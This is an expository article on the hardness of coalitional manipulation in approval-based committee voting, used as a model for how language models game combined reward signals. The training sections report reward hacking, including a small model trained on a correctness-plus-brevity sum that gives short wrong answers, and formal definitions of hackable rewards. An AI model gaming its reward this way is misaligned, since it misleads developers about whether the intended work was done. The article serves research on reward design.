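# Hardness of Manipulating Approval-Based Committee Votes as a Model for Gaming Combined Reward Signals

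## Background on approval committees, manipulation and combined rewards

Approval-based committee voting methods choose a fixed number of winners from ballots on which voters mark the candidates they find acceptable. For several of these methods, computer scientists have proved that finding a way for a group of voters to vote dishonestly and get a result that serves all of them is NP-hard, which roughly means that nobody knows a fast procedure that solves the problem in all cases. Developers of language models face a problem that looks similar. They often train a model on a single number computed from several scores, such as the correctness of an answer, its length and a rating from another model, and the model can learn to raise that number without doing the work that the scores stand for. The hardness results for voting raise the question of whether combining several scores also protects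 a reward from gaming.

No known theorem extends the hardness of manipulating a committee election to model training. Whether the hardness carries over therefore depends on how the parts of an election correspond to those of a training run, and both need definitions first.

### Approval ballots and committee rules

An approval-based committee election has candidates, voters and a committee size k. Each voter submits an approval ballot, the set of candidates that the voter accepts. An approval-based committee rule uses these ballots to select a committee of exactly k candidates, or several such committees if there is a tie. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (Lackner and Skowron, 2022) lists uses besides electing parliaments and boards of trustees, including diversifying search results and selecting blockchain validators.

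Five rules recur in the work on manipulation. All of them can be stated using aᵢ, the number of candidates on voter i's ballot, and xᵢ, the number of those candidates elected to the committee.

| Rule | Score of a committee | Winning committee has |
|---|---|---|
| Approval voting (AV) | Σ xᵢ | the highest score |
| Satisfaction approval voting (SAV) | Σ xᵢ / aᵢ | the highest score |
| Proportional approval voting (PAV) | Σ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/xᵢ) | the highest score |
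| Chamberlin–Courant (CC) | Σ min(1, xᵢ) | the highest score |
| Minimax approval voting (MAV) | max (aᵢ + k − 2xᵢ) | the lowest score |

AV elects the k candidates with the most approvals. SAV gives each voter one point, split evenly among the candidates they approve. PAV, which Thorvald Thiele proposed in the nineteenth century, counts a voter's first approved candidate on the committee as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3, and so on. CC counts the voters who approve at least one committee member. MAV selects the committee whose largest Hamming distance from any ballot is smallest, where Hamming distance is the number of candidates on which the ballot and the committee disagree.

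An example from Lackner and Skowron's book shows how much the rules can differ. An academic society elects a steering committee of four from seven candidates. Three members approve {a, b}, three approve {a, c}, two approve {a, d} and one approves {b, c, f}. The other three approve only e, only f and only g, respectively. AV elects a, b and c, with d and f tied for the last seat. PAV gives that seat to f, who adds a full point from the voter who approves only f and a third of a point from the voter who approves {b, c, f}, whereas d would add half a point from each of two voters. SAV elects the same committee as PAV. CC elects {a, e, f, g}, the only committee that includes at least one approved candidate for every voter, although e and g have one supporter each. Under MAV all of these committees tie, since each has some voter at distance five and no committee does better. A simpler case shows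 more clearly how MAV behaves. If 99 voters approve only a, one voter approves {b, c}, and there is a single seat, MAV elects b or c, because electing a would put the lone dissenter at distance three.

### Manipulation by one voter and by a coalition

A voter manipulates an election by casting a ballot that misstates their preferences to get a result they like better. *AI's War on Manipulation* (Faliszewski and Procaccia, 2010) gives the example of an invented country that must choose between big-endian (B), little-endian (L) and unary (U) encoding. Each voter ranks the three options, giving two points to the first, one to the second and none to the third. If everyone votes honestly, 104 voters rank L > B > U, 98 rank B > L > U and 7 rank U > B > L, so B beats L by 307 points to 306. A single supporter of L can force a tie by moving B from second place to last, which takes a point away from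 B. If all the supporters of L and B do the same to their rival, U wins with 216 points, although only 7 of the 209 voters prefer it.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that every reasonable voting rule for three or more candidates sometimes gives a voter a reason to misreport their preferences. Their theorem concerns elections with ranked ballots and one winner, and approval ballots allow some exceptions. Yang (2023) notes in *Complexity of Manipulating and Controlling Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* that AV is strategyproof for a lone voter who cares only about how many approved candidates win, meaning that such a voter never gains from a false ballot.

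That protection ends when voters form a coalition, a group that coordinates false ballots to get a committee its members prefer. Bredereck, Kaczmarczyk and Niedermeier (2018), in *On Coalitional Manipulation for Multiwinner Elections*, describe a jury of seven that picks two pieces of music for a graduation ceremony. Each member approves two pieces. The three juniors all approve the same two, one from a video game and one from a film. Two of the seniors approve two works by Mozart, and the other two approve two works by Beethoven. If everyone votes honestly, the game and film pieces win with three votes each, while every other piece gets two. The four seniors instead agree to approve the same Mozart work and the same Beethoven work, which then win with four votes each.

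In a single-winner election, a coalition can name the candidate it wants. A committee election may have exponentially many outcomes that the coalition's members would welcome, and they may rank those outcomes differently, so any analysis has to specify how the coalition judges a committee. Yang, for instance, counts a manipulation as successful only if every manipulator gets strictly more approved candidates on the committee than before. Hardness results usually also assume that the coalition knows all the other ballots and coordinates perfectly. Faliszewski and Procaccia justify these assumptions by explaining that a task that is hard under conditions so favourable to the manipulators is also hard under realistic ones.

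### Computational hardness as a barrier

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, accepted that manipulation is possible in principle and asked how much computation it takes. They proposed that a good voting rule should be "easy to use but hard to abuse", meaning that anyone can work out the winner quickly but a manipulator cannot find a false ballot that works in any feasible time. They compared this to cryptography, where encryption and authorised deciphering should be easy and unauthorised deciphering difficult.

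Their measure of difficulty comes from complexity theory. An algorithm counts as fast if its number of steps grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a fast algorithm can check. Manipulation is in NP whenever a fast algorithm can compute the winner, because anyone can check a proposed false ballot by running the election with it. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP has a fast translation into it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem would therefore yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP, and nobody has found one.

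Complexity theorists call such a translation a reduction. They prove a new problem hard by showing how to rewrite any instance of a known hard problem as an instance of the new one. The 1989 proof, for example, concerns second-order Copeland, a rule close to one that chess federations use to break ties. Candidates score a point for each rival they beat head to head, and among tied candidates the winner is the one whose beaten rivals have the highest total score. The known hard problem in this proof is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a list of clauses such as "X or not-Y or Z" can be set to true or false so that every clause contains at least one true term.

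Bartholdi and colleagues create a candidate for each clause and each term (X, not-X and so on) of a satisfiability problem, and add a candidate c whom the manipulator wants to elect. The clause candidates tie with c for first place but trail c by three points in the tie-break. Each clause candidate has beaten only three term candidates, the ones for the terms in its clause. The manipulator's ballot decides the only unsettled contests, which are between each term and its negation. A clause candidate catches up with c only if all three of its terms win these contests. If a losing term counts as true, c wins outright exactly when every clause contains a true term. A fast way to find the manipulative ballot would therefore be a fast way to solve satisfiability.

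Most familiar rules offer no such protection. Bartholdi and colleagues give a greedy procedure in which the manipulator ranks the favoured candidate first and fills each lower place with any candidate who would not overtake the favourite from there. The procedure finds a successful ballot, whenever one exists, under plurality, Borda, maximin and ordinary Copeland voting. It also does so under a rule that adds a third of the Borda score, a fifth of the Copeland score and two sevenths of the maximin score. Mixing several scores into one therefore does not by itself make manipulation hard, which matters when the scores are rewards. Some approval rules also fail the "easy to use" half of the proposal, because finding the winning committee under PAV, CC and MAV is NP-hard even when the ballots are honest. NP-hardness describes only the worst case, as Bartholdi and colleagues conceded, so many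 instances may still be easy.

Some problems are hard in general but manageable when some quantity, called the parameter, is small. Let n be the size of the input and p the parameter. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if an algorithm solves it in f(p) · nᶜ steps, where f may grow very fast but the exponent c does not depend on p. With n = 1,000 and p = 10, an algorithm that takes 2ᵖ · n steps needs about a million steps, while one that takes nᵖ steps needs 10³⁰. The second algorithm does not meet the definition because its exponent grows with p.

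The classes W[1] and W[2] lie above FPT, with W[2] the higher. If a problem with a given parameter is hard for either class, it almost certainly has no fixed-parameter algorithm for that parameter. The textbook example for W[1] is finding p points in a network that are all linked to one another. For W[2] it is Set Cover, which asks whether p sets from a given collection together contain every element. Hardness depends on the parameter as well as the problem, so the same manipulation problem can be intractable for small committees but tractable when some other quantity is small.

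### Training on several rewards

In reinforcement learning, the counterpart of the winning committee is a policy, the learned agent's probability distribution over outputs or actions. For a language model, the outputs are responses to a prompt, and training shifts the distribution towards responses with a higher reward. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Multi-Reward Hacking* how developers now combine several such rewards. For example, a verifier checks that an answer is correct while a second score rewards its format, length or style, or unit tests check a program while another term rewards its speed. Each score is a reward component, and an aggregation rule f combines a response's K components into the single number R = f(R₁, …, R_K) that training maximises. The rule is usually a weighted sum, w₁R₁ + … + w_K R_K. A developer who worries that a high score on one component will hide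 a failure on another can use the minimum of the components instead.

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), one of the main training methods for language models, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes the aggregated reward of each. It subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

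Only the aggregated number enters this calculation. If correctness and brevity are each worth one point and the rule adds them, a long correct answer and a short wrong one get the same reward. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on such a sum, counting a response as brief if it had fewer than 200 tokens (the word fragments a language model produces). Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, the model gave a wrong answer in eight tokens without showing any work. The same model trained on correctness alone worked through the problem in 205 tokens and got it right. Gaming here means raising the aggregated reward while doing worse on what the designers wanted.

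The formal notion behind it is due to Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π under two reward functions. The two form a hackable pair, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If J₁ is the reward used in training and J₂ is the true reward, moving from π to π′ looks like an improvement in training but lowers the true reward.

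Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the training reward counts each room as 1. This pair of rewards is unhackable because the two never rank any two selections of rooms in opposite orders. If the kitchen is instead worth 3, the pair is hackable, because the training reward ranks the attic and bedroom together (2 points) above the kitchen alone (1 point), while the true reward ranks them below it (2.5 against 3). If the rooms are replaced with reward components, the training reward is an equally weighted sum, and the pair stays unhackable with some error in the weights but becomes hackable when the error is larger.

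The safe version of the example depends on the robot choosing from a finite list of plans. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant. The condition is so severe because one bad pair of policies is enough to make the rewards hackable, even if training would never move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, therefore starts from a training reward that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy. In the formal statement in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), such a reward is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

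### Two places for a sum or a minimum

Sums and minimums appear in both literatures, but a shared name is not enough to match them. In an election, either can be used in the rule that combines the ballots or in the coalition's own judgement of the result.

MAV chooses the committee that minimizes the largest of the voters' distances aᵢ + k − 2xᵢ. Minimizing the sum of these distances instead gives AV, as Lackner and Skowron remark. The ballot sizes and k contribute a fixed amount to the sum, so the committee with the smallest total distance is the one with the largest Σ xᵢ.

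The coalition's judgement is a different matter. Bredereck and colleagues give each manipulator u a utility u(c) for every candidate c and define, for a committee S,

- utilitarian evaluation: Σᵤ Σ_c u(c), the sum of the members' utilities;
- egalitarian evaluation: minᵤ Σ_c u(c), the utility of the worst-off member.

In both formulas, c runs over the candidates in S. Suppose each of the four senior jurors gets one unit of utility for every winning piece they truly approve. Their compromise of one Mozart and one Beethoven gives each juror one unit, for a total of four. If all four had instead approved the two Mozart works, those works would have won and the total would still have been four, but the Beethoven enthusiasts would have had nothing. A utilitarian coalition is indifferent between the two plans, while an egalitarian one must choose the compromise.

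A coalition can judge outcomes by the sum or the minimum of its members' utilities under either kind of voting rule. Bredereck and colleagues proved that manipulation is NP-hard for an egalitarian coalition, which maximizes the minimum, and easy for a utilitarian one, which maximizes the sum. Their proof concerns a form of AV in which all voters approve the same number of candidates. This rule only adds up approvals, so the hardness comes from the minimum in the coalition's goal. A developer who replaces a weighted sum of reward components with their minimum changes the rule instead, and the hardness result gives no reason to think that this makes gaming harder. Applying the result would require finding something in training that corresponds to several manipulators, each with its own utility.

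The order of summing and taking the minimum also matters. Bredereck and colleagues define a candidate-wise egalitarian evaluation, Σ_c minᵤ u(c), which sums the lowest utility that any member assigns to each seated candidate. In their example, one manipulator values two seated candidates at 10 and 4, and the other values them at 1 and 5. The utilitarian value is 20, the egalitarian value is min(14, 6) = 6, and the candidate-wise value is 1 + 4 = 5. Reward training involves the same choice. The minimum per response takes the lowest reward component of each output and averages these over outputs, whereas the minimum of averages first averages each component over outputs and then takes the lowest average. The results differ when outputs fail on different components. Suppose a policy produces two outputs equally often. One is correct but long and scores 1 for correctness and 0 for brevity, while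 the other is short but wrong and scores 0 and 1. The minimum per response is 0, because each output has a component at 0, while the minimum of averages is 1/2, because each component averages 1/2 over the two outputs.

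## Maximising a coalition's total is easy, protecting its worst-off member is hard

The contrast between utilitarian and egalitarian coalitions is a result about one voting rule, ℓ-Bloc, which is AV with exactly ℓ approvals on every ballot. Each voter names one favourite if ℓ = 1, and approves as many candidates as there are seats if ℓ = k, as the jury members did when they approved two pieces of music each. Poland has used a variant of the rule to elect its Board of Research Excellence.

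Meir, Procaccia and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Strategic Behavior in Multi-Winner Elections*, had already studied a lone manipulator who knows every other ballot, assigns a utility to each candidate and values a committee at the sum of its members' utilities. They asked whether some ballot produces a committee worth at least a given threshold, if ties always go against the manipulator. Suppose there are three seats, each voter approves three candidates, and the other voters have given five candidates 8, 5, 5, 5 and 3 points. The manipulator can add only one point to any candidate, so the leader will win and the last candidate will lose regardless. The best ballot approves the manipulator's two favourites among the three candidates with 5 points and gives the third approval to the leader. The same reasoning gives a fast algorithm whenever the number of approvals per voter, ℓ, is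 at most the number of seats, k.

Bredereck and colleagues extend this model to r manipulators, with n honest voters and m candidates. The manipulators succeed if they can cast r ballots that elect a committee worth at least q under the coalition's evaluation. The coalition is fixed, so nobody leaves it even if the plan makes them worse off.

### Merging the manipulators into one

The running example in Bredereck and colleagues has two manipulators and the six pieces of music on the jury's list: two by Beethoven (B1, B2), two by Mozart (M1, M2), one from a game (G) and one from a film (F). The last two rows of the table give each column's sum and minimum.

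| | B1 | B2 | M1 | M2 | G | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First manipulator | 10 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second manipulator | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 11 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The B1 and M1 columns contain the utilities from the earlier example of the three evaluations. For the committee {B1, M1}, the bottom two rows are enough to compute the utilitarian value (11 + 9 = 20) and the candidate-wise value (1 + 4 = 5), but not the egalitarian value of 6.

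This shortcut works for every committee. A utilitarian coalition adds up utilities over its members and over the seated candidates, and the order of two sums does not matter:

Σᵤ Σ_c u(c) = Σ_c Σᵤ u(c) = Σ_c u′(c), where u′(c) = Σᵤ u(c).

The coalition therefore has the same goal as a single manipulator with the utility function u′. Candidate-wise egalitarian evaluation takes the minimum utility for each candidate and then adds these minimums up, so the coalition can again be treated as a single manipulator, with u′(c) = minᵤ u(c). In both cases, each candidate has a value that does not depend on who else is on the committee.

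An egalitarian coalition has no such function. With one seat, its best choice is M1, which gives the worse-off manipulator 4. With two seats, its best choice is {B1, M2}, which gives the manipulators 10 and 8. If B1 then withdraws, the best remaining pair is {B2, M1}, which gives them 9 and 7. M2 gives the first manipulator nothing, so it helps the coalition only alongside a candidate that gives that manipulator enough. Bredereck and colleagues use these cases to prove that no ranking of the candidates, fixed in advance, can reproduce an egalitarian coalition's choices.

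Merging the manipulators can leave one of them worse off. Suppose every voter names one favourite and there are two seats. Two honest voters choose G and a third chooses M2. If the two manipulators also vote honestly, one for B1 and the other for M2, the winners are G and M2, and the coalition's total is 7, all of it going to the second manipulator. If both vote for B1 instead, G and B1 win and the total rises to 11, but the second manipulator's share falls from 7 to 1. The utilitarian goal makes sense mainly for coalitions whose members can compensate one another, for example with money.

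### Buying seats with approvals

With a single utility function, the manipulators search for ballots by deciding how to divide a limited number of approvals among the candidates. They have rℓ approvals in total and can give at most r to any one candidate. Each candidate c has a value u′(c) and needs a certain number of extra approvals to win a seat. The search is complicated because this number depends on the score that is enough for a seat, which in turn depends on how the manipulators distribute their approvals.

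The algorithm gets around this by trying every possibility for two facts about the final result. One is the lowest score z of any winner. The other is the weakest winner w, meaning the winner with score z who comes last in the order that the election uses to break ties. (An optimistic or pessimistic coalition, which expects ties to go its way or against it, can sort the candidates by u′ to get such an order.) For each pair of z and w, the algorithm does the following:

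1. Seat every candidate who beats w on the honest votes alone, and discard the pair if no seat is left for w.
2. Give w the approvals needed to reach exactly z, and discard the pair if w already has more than z or needs more than r.
3. Price every other candidate c at z − s(c) approvals if c wins ties against w and at z + 1 − s(c) otherwise, where s(c) is the candidate's score from the honest voters. Candidates who cost more than r are out of reach.
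4. Fill the remaining seats with the most valuable combination of candidates that the remaining approvals can buy.

In the jury example, the three juniors give G and F three approvals each, and the four seniors have eight approvals to give. As before, each senior gets one unit of utility for every winning piece they truly approve, so u′ is 2 for each classical piece and 0 for G and F. Suppose ties go to whichever piece comes first in the order B1, B2, M1, M2, G, F, and take z = 4 and w = M1. No piece beats M1 on the juniors' votes alone. M1 needs four approvals from the seniors, leaving four approvals for the other seat. B1 and B2 need four each. G and F need two each, since they lose ties against M1 and must reach a score of 5. M2 needs five, which is more than four seniors can give. The best choice is B1 or B2, so all four seniors approve M1 and, say, B1.

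The fourth step is a version of the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable selection of items whose total weight stays within a limit. Here a candidate's weight is the number of approvals it needs, and the number of candidates selected must equal the number of open seats. The knapsack problem is NP-hard in general, but the hard cases need very large weights. Dynamic programming, a standard method, works through all possible total weights, so it is fast when there are few of them. Under ℓ-Bloc no candidate needs more than r approvals, so the total weight of k candidates is at most kr.

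Cumulative voting, which lets each voter divide a fixed number of points freely among the candidates, has no such cap. Meir and colleagues proved that manipulating it is NP-complete even for a lone manipulator. Their reduction turns a knapsack item of weight w into a candidate who is w points short of a seat, and these weights can have many digits. The problem becomes easy again if the manipulator values every candidate at either 0 or 1, because all desired candidates are then equally valuable and the manipulator can support those who already have the most points.

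Each manipulator must approve exactly ℓ candidates, so a coalition may have more approvals than it wants. It can give the extra approvals to candidates who will win anyway, to candidates too far behind to win, and to others as long as they stay below the winning score. If any approvals are still left over, no set of ballots produces the assumed z and w, so the algorithm discards the pair.

A coalition may have to cast different ballots to use up its approvals safely. Suppose four candidates have equal scores, there is one seat, and three manipulators who want a to win must approve three candidates each. If they all approve {a, b, c}, then a ties with b and c. If they instead approve {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {a, c, d}, then a gets three extra approvals and every rival gets two. Once the coalition knows how many approvals each candidate should get, it can find suitable ballots without further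 search. It lists the approvals candidate by candidate and deals them out to the manipulators in turn. Nobody receives the same candidate twice, because no candidate gets more approvals than there are manipulators.

The knapsack step takes O(k²mr) time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a constant multiple of k²mr. There are at most m(n + r) pairs of z and w, so the whole algorithm takes O(k²m²r(n + r)) time, which is polynomial. Bredereck and colleagues give the bound as O(k²m²(n + r)) in their 2019 preprint, but their proof yields the extra factor r.

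If ℓ = k, a simpler algorithm takes only O(m(m + n + r)) time. All manipulators can cast the same ballot, approving the committee they want to elect. A manipulator who approves someone outside that committee must have left out one of its members, and moving the approval to that member can only help. With 100 candidates, 10 seats, 1,000 honest voters and 50 manipulators, m(m + n + r) is 115,000, whereas there are about 17 trillion possible committees.

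### Choosing a committee that leaves nobody out

For an egalitarian coalition, the problem is hard even before considering how its members should vote. Bredereck and colleagues first study tie-breaking by itself, where several candidates with the same score compete for the remaining seats. The tie-breaking rule is optimistic, meaning that it picks the committee the coalition likes best, so applying it requires finding that committee.

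The proof that this is NP-hard is a reduction from Set Cover, here with h sets to choose. It translates the parts as follows:

- each set becomes a candidate;
- each element becomes a manipulator;
- a manipulator has utility 1 for a candidate if the element belongs to the set, and utility 0 otherwise;
- the committee has h seats, and the threshold q is 1.

The worst-off manipulator gets a utility of at least 1 exactly when every manipulator values at least one winner. In the original problem, this means that the chosen sets together contain every element.

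Take the elements 1 to 6 and the sets a = {1, 2, 3, 4}, b = {1, 3, 5} and c = {2, 4, 6}, with two seats to fill. The summed utilities of the three candidates are 4, 3 and 3. A utilitarian coalition seats a with either b or c for a total of 7, which leaves manipulator 6 or 5, respectively, with nothing. An egalitarian coalition has to pass over a, the most popular candidate, and seat b and c, which lowers the total to 6 but gives each manipulator one unit. Checking every pair is easy with three candidates, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable as candidates and seats are added.

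The coalition's task is closely related to MAV. If each manipulator has utility 1 for the same number of candidates, the distance aᵢ + k − 2xᵢ is largest for the manipulator with the fewest useful winners. Choosing the best committee for the worst-off manipulator then means computing the MAV winner from the coalition's honest ballots.

The problem is easy under pessimistic tie-breaking, which picks the committee that the coalition likes least. The value of that committee is a minimum over committees of a minimum over manipulators, and the order of two minimums doesn't matter. An algorithm can therefore find the tied candidates that each manipulator likes least and take the smallest of the r results, which takes O(rm log m) time. Under optimistic tie-breaking, the value is a maximum over committees of a minimum over manipulators, and swapping the order can change the result.

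### From a tie to an election

A real coalition has to influence the votes and may not be able to count on favourable tie-breaking. Bredereck and colleagues therefore build an election around the tie in which the manipulators can choose freely among the tied candidates. They set the scores from the honest voters as follows:

- at least 2r + 3 approvals for any candidate who is meant to be sure of a seat;
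- exactly r + 2 approvals for each contested candidate;
- at most 1 approval for each of a number of dummy candidates.

The manipulators can add at most r approvals to any score. A contested candidate therefore ends with at most 2r + 2, too few to displace a sure winner. A dummy ends with at most r + 1, too few to overtake a contested candidate. A single approval lifts a contested candidate above all contested candidates who receive none, so the coalition can elect any selection of them by approving each chosen candidate once and giving its other approvals to dummies. This leaves no ties, so the tie-breaking rule doesn't matter.

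In the example with six manipulators, let ℓ = 1, and let 24 honest voters give a, b and c eight approvals each. One manipulator approves b, another approves c, and the other four approve four different dummies. The winners are b and c, with nine approvals each, ahead of a with eight.

If the coalition has too few approvals to fill the contested seats, the construction adds manipulators who value every candidate at q. Any committee satisfies them, so they add approvals without changing which committees are good enough. The reduction needs at most k of these manipulators.

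Egalitarian manipulation of ℓ-Bloc is therefore NP-hard for every ℓ and every tie-breaking rule, including pessimistic tie-breaking, which suits a coalition that wants its plan to work however ties are broken. Yang proved that manipulation under AV and several other approval rules is also NP-hard for coalitions with a different goal that doesn't involve summing utilities.

### Small committees, small coalitions and simple utilities

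A small committee does not make the problem tractable. The reduction turns Set Cover's parameter, the number of sets to choose, into the committee size k, so egalitarian manipulation is W[2]-hard with parameter k, even if all utilities are 0 or 1 and each manipulator needs only one useful winner.

The Set Cover reduction creates a manipulator for every element, so it does not rule out a fast method for small coalitions. For these, Bredereck and colleagues use a second reduction to show that the problem is W[1]-hard even when the parameter is r + k, the number of manipulators plus the number of seats. This reduction starts from a problem about a network whose points come in h colours, where the task is to choose one point of each colour so that all the chosen points are linked to one another.

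The candidates are the points and links of the network, plus one candidate who is certain to win a seat. If there are h colours, the committee has room for h points, one link for each pair of colours, and the certain winner. With three colours there are 7 seats and 18 manipulators, however large the network is.

Three of the 18 manipulators reach their threshold only if the committee contains a point of their colour, and three more only if it contains a link between their pair of colours. The other 12 come in pairs, and both partners reach their threshold only if the chosen link ends at the chosen point. Suppose each colour has nine points, numbered 1 to 9, and the threshold is 10. One manipulator values point 4 at 4 and every relevant link that ends there at 6, while the partner values the point at 6 and those links at 4. If the committee contains point 4 and a link that ends there, both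 get 10. If the link ends at point 7 instead, it is worth 3 to the first manipulator and 7 to the partner, so their totals are 7 and 13 and the first falls short. A mismatch always leaves one of the two below the threshold.

This proof needs many different utility values, since each point of a colour needs its own number. The problem becomes fixed-parameter tractable if the number of manipulators r and the number of distinct utility values d are both small. Limiting only one of them is not enough, because the network proof shows hardness for small coalitions with many utility values, and the Set Cover proof shows it for large coalitions with only two values.

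The reason the combination helps is that many candidates become interchangeable. Call the list of utilities (u₁(c), …, u_r(c)) the type of candidate c. There are at most dʳ types, even if there are thousands of candidates, and a committee's worth to each manipulator depends only on how many candidates of each type it contains. Let N_t be the number of available candidates of type t, x_t the number on the committee, and t_j the utility that manipulator j assigns to a candidate of this type. The best committee is the solution of an integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints and whole-number variables:

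maximise s subject to

- x_t ≤ N_t for every type t,
- Σ_t x_t = k,
- Σ_t x_t · t_j ≥ s for every manipulator j.

The first constraint limits the committee to the available candidates of each type, and the second fills all the seats. The third keeps s from exceeding any manipulator's utility, so maximising s maximises the utility of the worst-off member.

Suppose three manipulators have to agree on four winners from 30 candidates. Two candidates have type (1, 1, 0), eight have type (1, 0, 0), ten have type (0, 1, 0) and ten have type (0, 0, 1). There are 27,405 possible committees, but the program uses only four counts, one for each type, and s. Its solution takes both candidates of type (1, 1, 0) and two of type (0, 0, 1), which gives every manipulator two units. Three units each is impossible, because the third manipulator would need three of the four seats, and the one remaining winner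 could give the other two manipulators at most one unit each.

Integer programs are NP-hard in general, but Hendrik Lenstra proved in 1983 that they are fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the number of variables. Here that number is at most dʳ + 1. With utilities of 0 and 1 (d = 2), three manipulators (r = 3) produce at most 8 types, ten produce at most 1,024, and twenty can produce more than a million. The guarantee is therefore most useful for small groups, so it is also relevant to training signals that combine only a few rewards.

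In a full election the program must also track approvals. Bredereck and colleagues sort the candidates by type and by their distance from the lowest winning score, which multiplies the number of variables by roughly r. They then solve one program for each combination of the lowest winning score, the number of candidates the manipulators lift above it, and the number of candidates that finish exactly on it. There are at most (n + r)m² combinations, so the problem remains fixed-parameter tractable.

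### Finding the ballots for a known target

Although egalitarian manipulation is hard, a coalition that has already chosen a target committee can easily work out whether and how it can elect that committee. It assigns the value 1 to each member of the target and 0 to every other candidate. Because this is a single utility function, the algorithm for utilitarian coalitions can decide whether the manipulators can reach a total of k, the committee size, and so elect the whole target. If they can, the algorithm also finds the ballots. An egalitarian coalition can test any committee this way, but there may be too many to test. With 20 candidates for 10 seats, there are 184,756 possible targets.

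Second-order Copeland voting is hard to manipulate for a different reason. The manipulator knows from the start which candidate should win, and the hard part is finding a ballot that elects that candidate. In the hard elections under ℓ-Bloc, one approval is enough to seat any contested candidate, and the hard part is finding a committee that satisfies every manipulator. This difficulty protects the election only while the coalition has no such committee in mind. If the members' interests happen to align, or a rule of thumb leads them to an acceptable compromise, they can quickly work out how to vote.

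## Manipulation under the main approval rules

The results on ℓ-Bloc assume that every ballot has a fixed size and that manipulators can have any utilities. Under most approval rules, voters choose how many candidates to approve. The simplest assumption is that they want as many of the candidates they approve of as possible on the committee. Such a voter sometimes cannot gain from a false ballot. The difficulty of manipulation therefore matters only when the rule lets a voter or a coalition gain from voting falsely.

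### When one voter can gain

Under AV, a lone voter cannot gain by lying if ties are broken by a fixed order of the candidates. Any false ballot can be reached from the honest one by leaving out approved candidates and adding disapproved ones, one at a time. Leaving out an approved candidate lowers only that candidate's score, so it can only lose that candidate a seat. Adding a disapproved candidate raises only that candidate's score, so the committee changes only if that candidate takes someone else's seat. Neither change can increase the number of approved winners.

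The argument fails for voters with finer preferences. A voter who approves a and b but prefers a to b can gain by dropping b when the two compete for the last seat.

Even voters who care only about the number of approved winners can manipulate SAV. *Computational Aspects of Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with two seats and three candidates. Three voters approve only a, one approves only c, one approves {b, c}, and the last voter truly approves {a, b}. If the last voter is honest, a gets 3.5 points, c gets 1.5 and b gets 1, so a and c win. If the last voter approves only b, b gets that voter's whole point and ties with c at 1.5. With alphabetical tie-breaking, a and b win, and the last voter gets two winners it truly approves instead of one.

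The same trick works under PAV, which gives less weight to each additional winner a voter approves. Peters's *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* describes an election with three seats in which three voters approve {a, b, c} and two approve {a, b, d}. PAV elects {a, b, c} with a score of 8.5, against about 8.17 for {a, b, d}. If one of the last two voters approves only d, the scores become 7 and about 7.33, so {a, b, d} wins. That voter keeps a and b, whom the others elect anyway, and gains d. Social choice theorists call this Hylland free riding.

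Lackner and Skowron found that AV is the only strategyproof rule in their survey, which also covers CC and MAV. They also measured how often some voter can gain from a false ballot, and concluded that rules that more closely resemble AV are less manipulable. Rules that give small groups more than their proportional share of seats, as CC tends to do, were the most manipulable.

### Why proportional rules cannot be strategyproof

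AV is strategyproof, but it can leave minorities unrepresented. With three seats, if two voters approve {a, b, c} and one approves only d, AV elects a, b and c, although d has the support of a third of the voters. Peters proved that, under fairly general conditions, no rule can both be strategyproof and guarantee minorities representation.

Suppose there are k ≥ 3 seats and at least k + 1 candidates, and the number of voters n is a multiple of k. Then no approval-based committee rule that always selects exactly one committee has all of these properties:

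- **Weak efficiency:** if at least k candidates have one or more approvals, no candidate without approvals wins.
- **Proportionality:** if any two ballots are either identical or have no candidate in common, and at least n/k voters approve c and nobody else, then c wins.
- **Strategyproofness:** a voter who leaves truly approved candidates off the ballot never gets all the approved winners that an honest ballot would have produced plus at least one more.

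Each requirement is weak. The proportionality condition applies only when voters fall into separate parties, and only to parties with a single candidate. The strategyproofness condition covers only voters who omit some of the candidates they approve of.

Peters used a satisfiability solver to find the core of the proof, which involves three voters, three seats and four candidates. Suppose the ballots are {a, b}, {c} and {d}. Proportionality requires seats for c and d, and the third seat goes to a or b, say a. Now suppose the second voter truly approves {a, c}. The committee must still be {a, c, d}, because otherwise this voter could drop a from the ballot, recreate the first election and get both approved candidates. Next, let the first voter approve only b. Proportionality requires seats for b and d. The third seat must go to c, because if it went to a, a first voter who truly approves {a,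 b} could drop a from the ballot and get both approved candidates instead of one.

The argument continues through 14 elections. In the last one, the ballots are {a, b}, {c} and {a, d}, and the earlier steps force the committee {a, b, c}. But the third voter can recreate the first election by dropping a from their ballot, and then gets both a and d, which contradicts strategyproofness. Peters then extended the result to larger elections by hand. The original 2018 proof had a gap in one of these extensions, and Peters repaired it in 2020 by adding weak efficiency to the conditions.

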